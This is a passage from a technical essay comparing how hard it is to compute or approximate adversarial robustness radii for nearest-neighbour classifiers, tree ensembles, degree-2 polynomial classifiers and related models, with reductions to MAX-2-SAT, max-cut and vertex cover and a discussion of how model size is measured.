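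The same is true of Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers, as the following construction shows. It does not come from a published paper. To represent the clause "p or q", we place four training points at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the features for p and q, with identical values in all other features. The first point is negative and the rest are positive. The cell boundaries are at 0.5, so the classifier computes the same function as a depth-2 tree for that clause. A vote among such classifiers therefore encodes MAX-2-SAT, and the vote's robustness radius is NP-hard to compute even though each classifier has only four training points.

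Bassan and colleagues call a class of models closed under ensemble construction if one can convert any vote among its models into a single model of the same class in polynomial time. Neural networks have this property, but trees and linear models don't. An ensemble of networks is therefore no harder to analyse, up to polynomial factors, than a single network.

The property, which they link to expressiveness, depends on how compactly a class can represent a vote. Single trees can realise any labelling but still lack the property, because a tree for a majority vote needs exponentially many leaves.

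### Polynomials of degree 2

Polynomial classifiers of degree 2 lie between linear models and networks in expressive power. Their scores can contain products of two features, so the effect of changing one feature can depend on the value of another. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* shows that checking their ℓ∞ robustness exactly is NP-hard.

A special case shows where the conflicts come from. Give each vertex of a graph a feature zᵢ, let the input be all zeros, and let the score be

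−c − Σ zᵢzⱼ, summed over the edges, with c > 0.

To raise the score, we want the two ends of each edge to have opposite signs. The score is linear in each feature separately, so with an ℓ∞ budget of ε it is best to move every feature to ε or −ε. If the graph has E edges and at most M of them can have ends with opposite signs, then

r* = √(c / (2M − E)).

A path with three edges has M = 3, so its radius is √(c/3). A triangle also has three edges, but only two of them can have ends with opposite signs, so M = 1 and its radius is √c. Finding M is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

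Unlike the radius of a depth-2 ensemble, this radius has a useful approximation algorithm. The algorithm replaces each number zᵢ with a vector of length at most ε, and each product zᵢzⱼ with the inner product of the corresponding vectors. A solver can find the best vectors in polynomial time. In the triangle, they point 120° apart and raise the score by 1.5ε², while real numbers can raise it by only ε². The relaxed problem therefore certifies a radius of at least √(c/1.5), or about 0.82√c.

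To turn the vectors back into numbers, the algorithm projects them onto a random direction. This preserves every inner product on average, so the expected score equals the relaxed score. With n features, the largest change is very likely to be at most O(√(log n)) times the budget. After a few repetitions, the algorithm almost certainly finds an attack of that size, unless the relaxation already rules out an attack within the original budget. Binary search then approximates the ℓ∞ radius to within a factor of O(√(log n)).

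A much better ratio would improve on the best known algorithm for quadratic programming over values of ±1, which achieves a ratio of O(log n) for the score. Multiplying all the changes by γ multiplies a purely quadratic score by γ², so a ratio of γ for the perturbation gives a ratio of γ² for the score.

For depth-2 ensembles, in contrast, no efficient algorithm can approximate the radius within a polynomial ratio unless P = NP. Both models involve conflicts between pairs of features, but with a polynomial, larger changes can make up for the pairs that conflict. In an ensemble, moving a feature further past a threshold has no further effect. The two models no longer differ in this way when the features are yes/no, because each leaf of a depth-2 tree is then a product of at most two factors of the form xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. Every depth-2 ensemble is then a polynomial of degree 2, and even feasibility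 is NP-complete. Conflicts between features can explain why the exact radius is hard to compute, but not how closely we can approximate it.

### What would count against this explanation

Some conflicting choices are easy to resolve. Suppose a model predicts the positive class only if *all* its depth-2 trees vote yes. Each leaf that votes no rules out one combination of two test results, so the positive inputs are the solutions of a 2-SAT problem, which can be solved in linear time. To find the ℓ∞ radius at a negative input, we pick a perturbation budget, fix the test results that it cannot change, solve the remaining 2-SAT problem, and repeat for other budgets. The choices conflict just as they do under a majority vote, but computing the radius takes only polynomial time.

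Minimising the number of changed features remains NP-hard in this model. If each tree requires "p or q" for the endpoints p and q of one edge of a graph, and the input is all zeros, the smallest set of features to change is a minimum vertex cover.

So conflict makes the radius hard to compute only if it is also hard to find choices that are compatible and close to the input. With this condition, the explanation nearly repeats what the hardness proofs show. A class that can encode 3-SAT in this way is unlikely to have a radius that is easy to compute, because that would prove P = NP.

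A class would be strong evidence against the explanation if its radius were NP-hard to compute even with small numbers and its choices shared no features and no constraint except a single budget. None of the classes compared here meets both conditions, but they are a small selection, and researchers chose many of them because a proof or an algorithm was feasible.

### The size of the input

One objection to the whole comparison is that polynomial time is defined relative to the size of the input, and each model has its own measure of size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* measures a diagram by its number of edges and a network by the number of digits in its weights. Chen and colleagues count trees and leaves, and results for nearest neighbours use the number of training points.

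Measuring size in leaves instead of digits changes it by at most a polynomial factor, as long as the thresholds aren't extremely long numbers. The choice of unit therefore cannot make an NP-hard problem solvable in polynomial time, unless the problem is only weakly NP-hard.

More importantly, the same function can have very different sizes in different models. For two functions of 101 yes/no features, the table gives the minimum size for trees and a sufficient size for the other models. The parity function is positive when the number of ones is odd.

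| Model | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 101 weights | impossible |
| Single tree | more than 10¹⁵ leaves | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ leaves |
| Free decision diagram | 2,601 nodes | 201 nodes |
| Euclidean 1-nearest neighbour | 2 training points | 102 training points |
| ReLU network | no hidden neurons | 101 hidden neurons |

The nearest-neighbour classifier for parity stores points along the diagonal from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). An input with s ones is closest to the point whose coordinates all equal s/101.

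A polynomial-time algorithm for single trees does not help with parity, because a tree that computes parity is too large to store. We could also make any ensemble look easy by adding exponentially many unused leaves, since trying every combination would then take time polynomial in the size of the enlarged input. Hardness therefore depends on how a model represents a function, and the fact that trees are easier than ensembles does not mean that they compute simpler functions.

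The difference in size also affects practical comparisons. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier that stores 60,000 MNIST images holds about 47 million numbers, while an ensemble of 200 trees of depth 8 has at most 51,200 leaves. A quadratic-time algorithm would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 3 × 10⁹ for the ensemble.

We can reduce this problem by measuring every model against the same training set. With N training examples, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier stores N points, and an ordinary decision tree has at most N leaves because each leaf holds at least one example. Both radii can therefore be computed in time polynomial in N and the number of features. An ensemble of K trees has at most KN leaves, but there are up to N^K ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The hardness proofs for ensembles use trees with only three or four leaves, so limiting each tree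 to N leaves does not exclude the hard cases.
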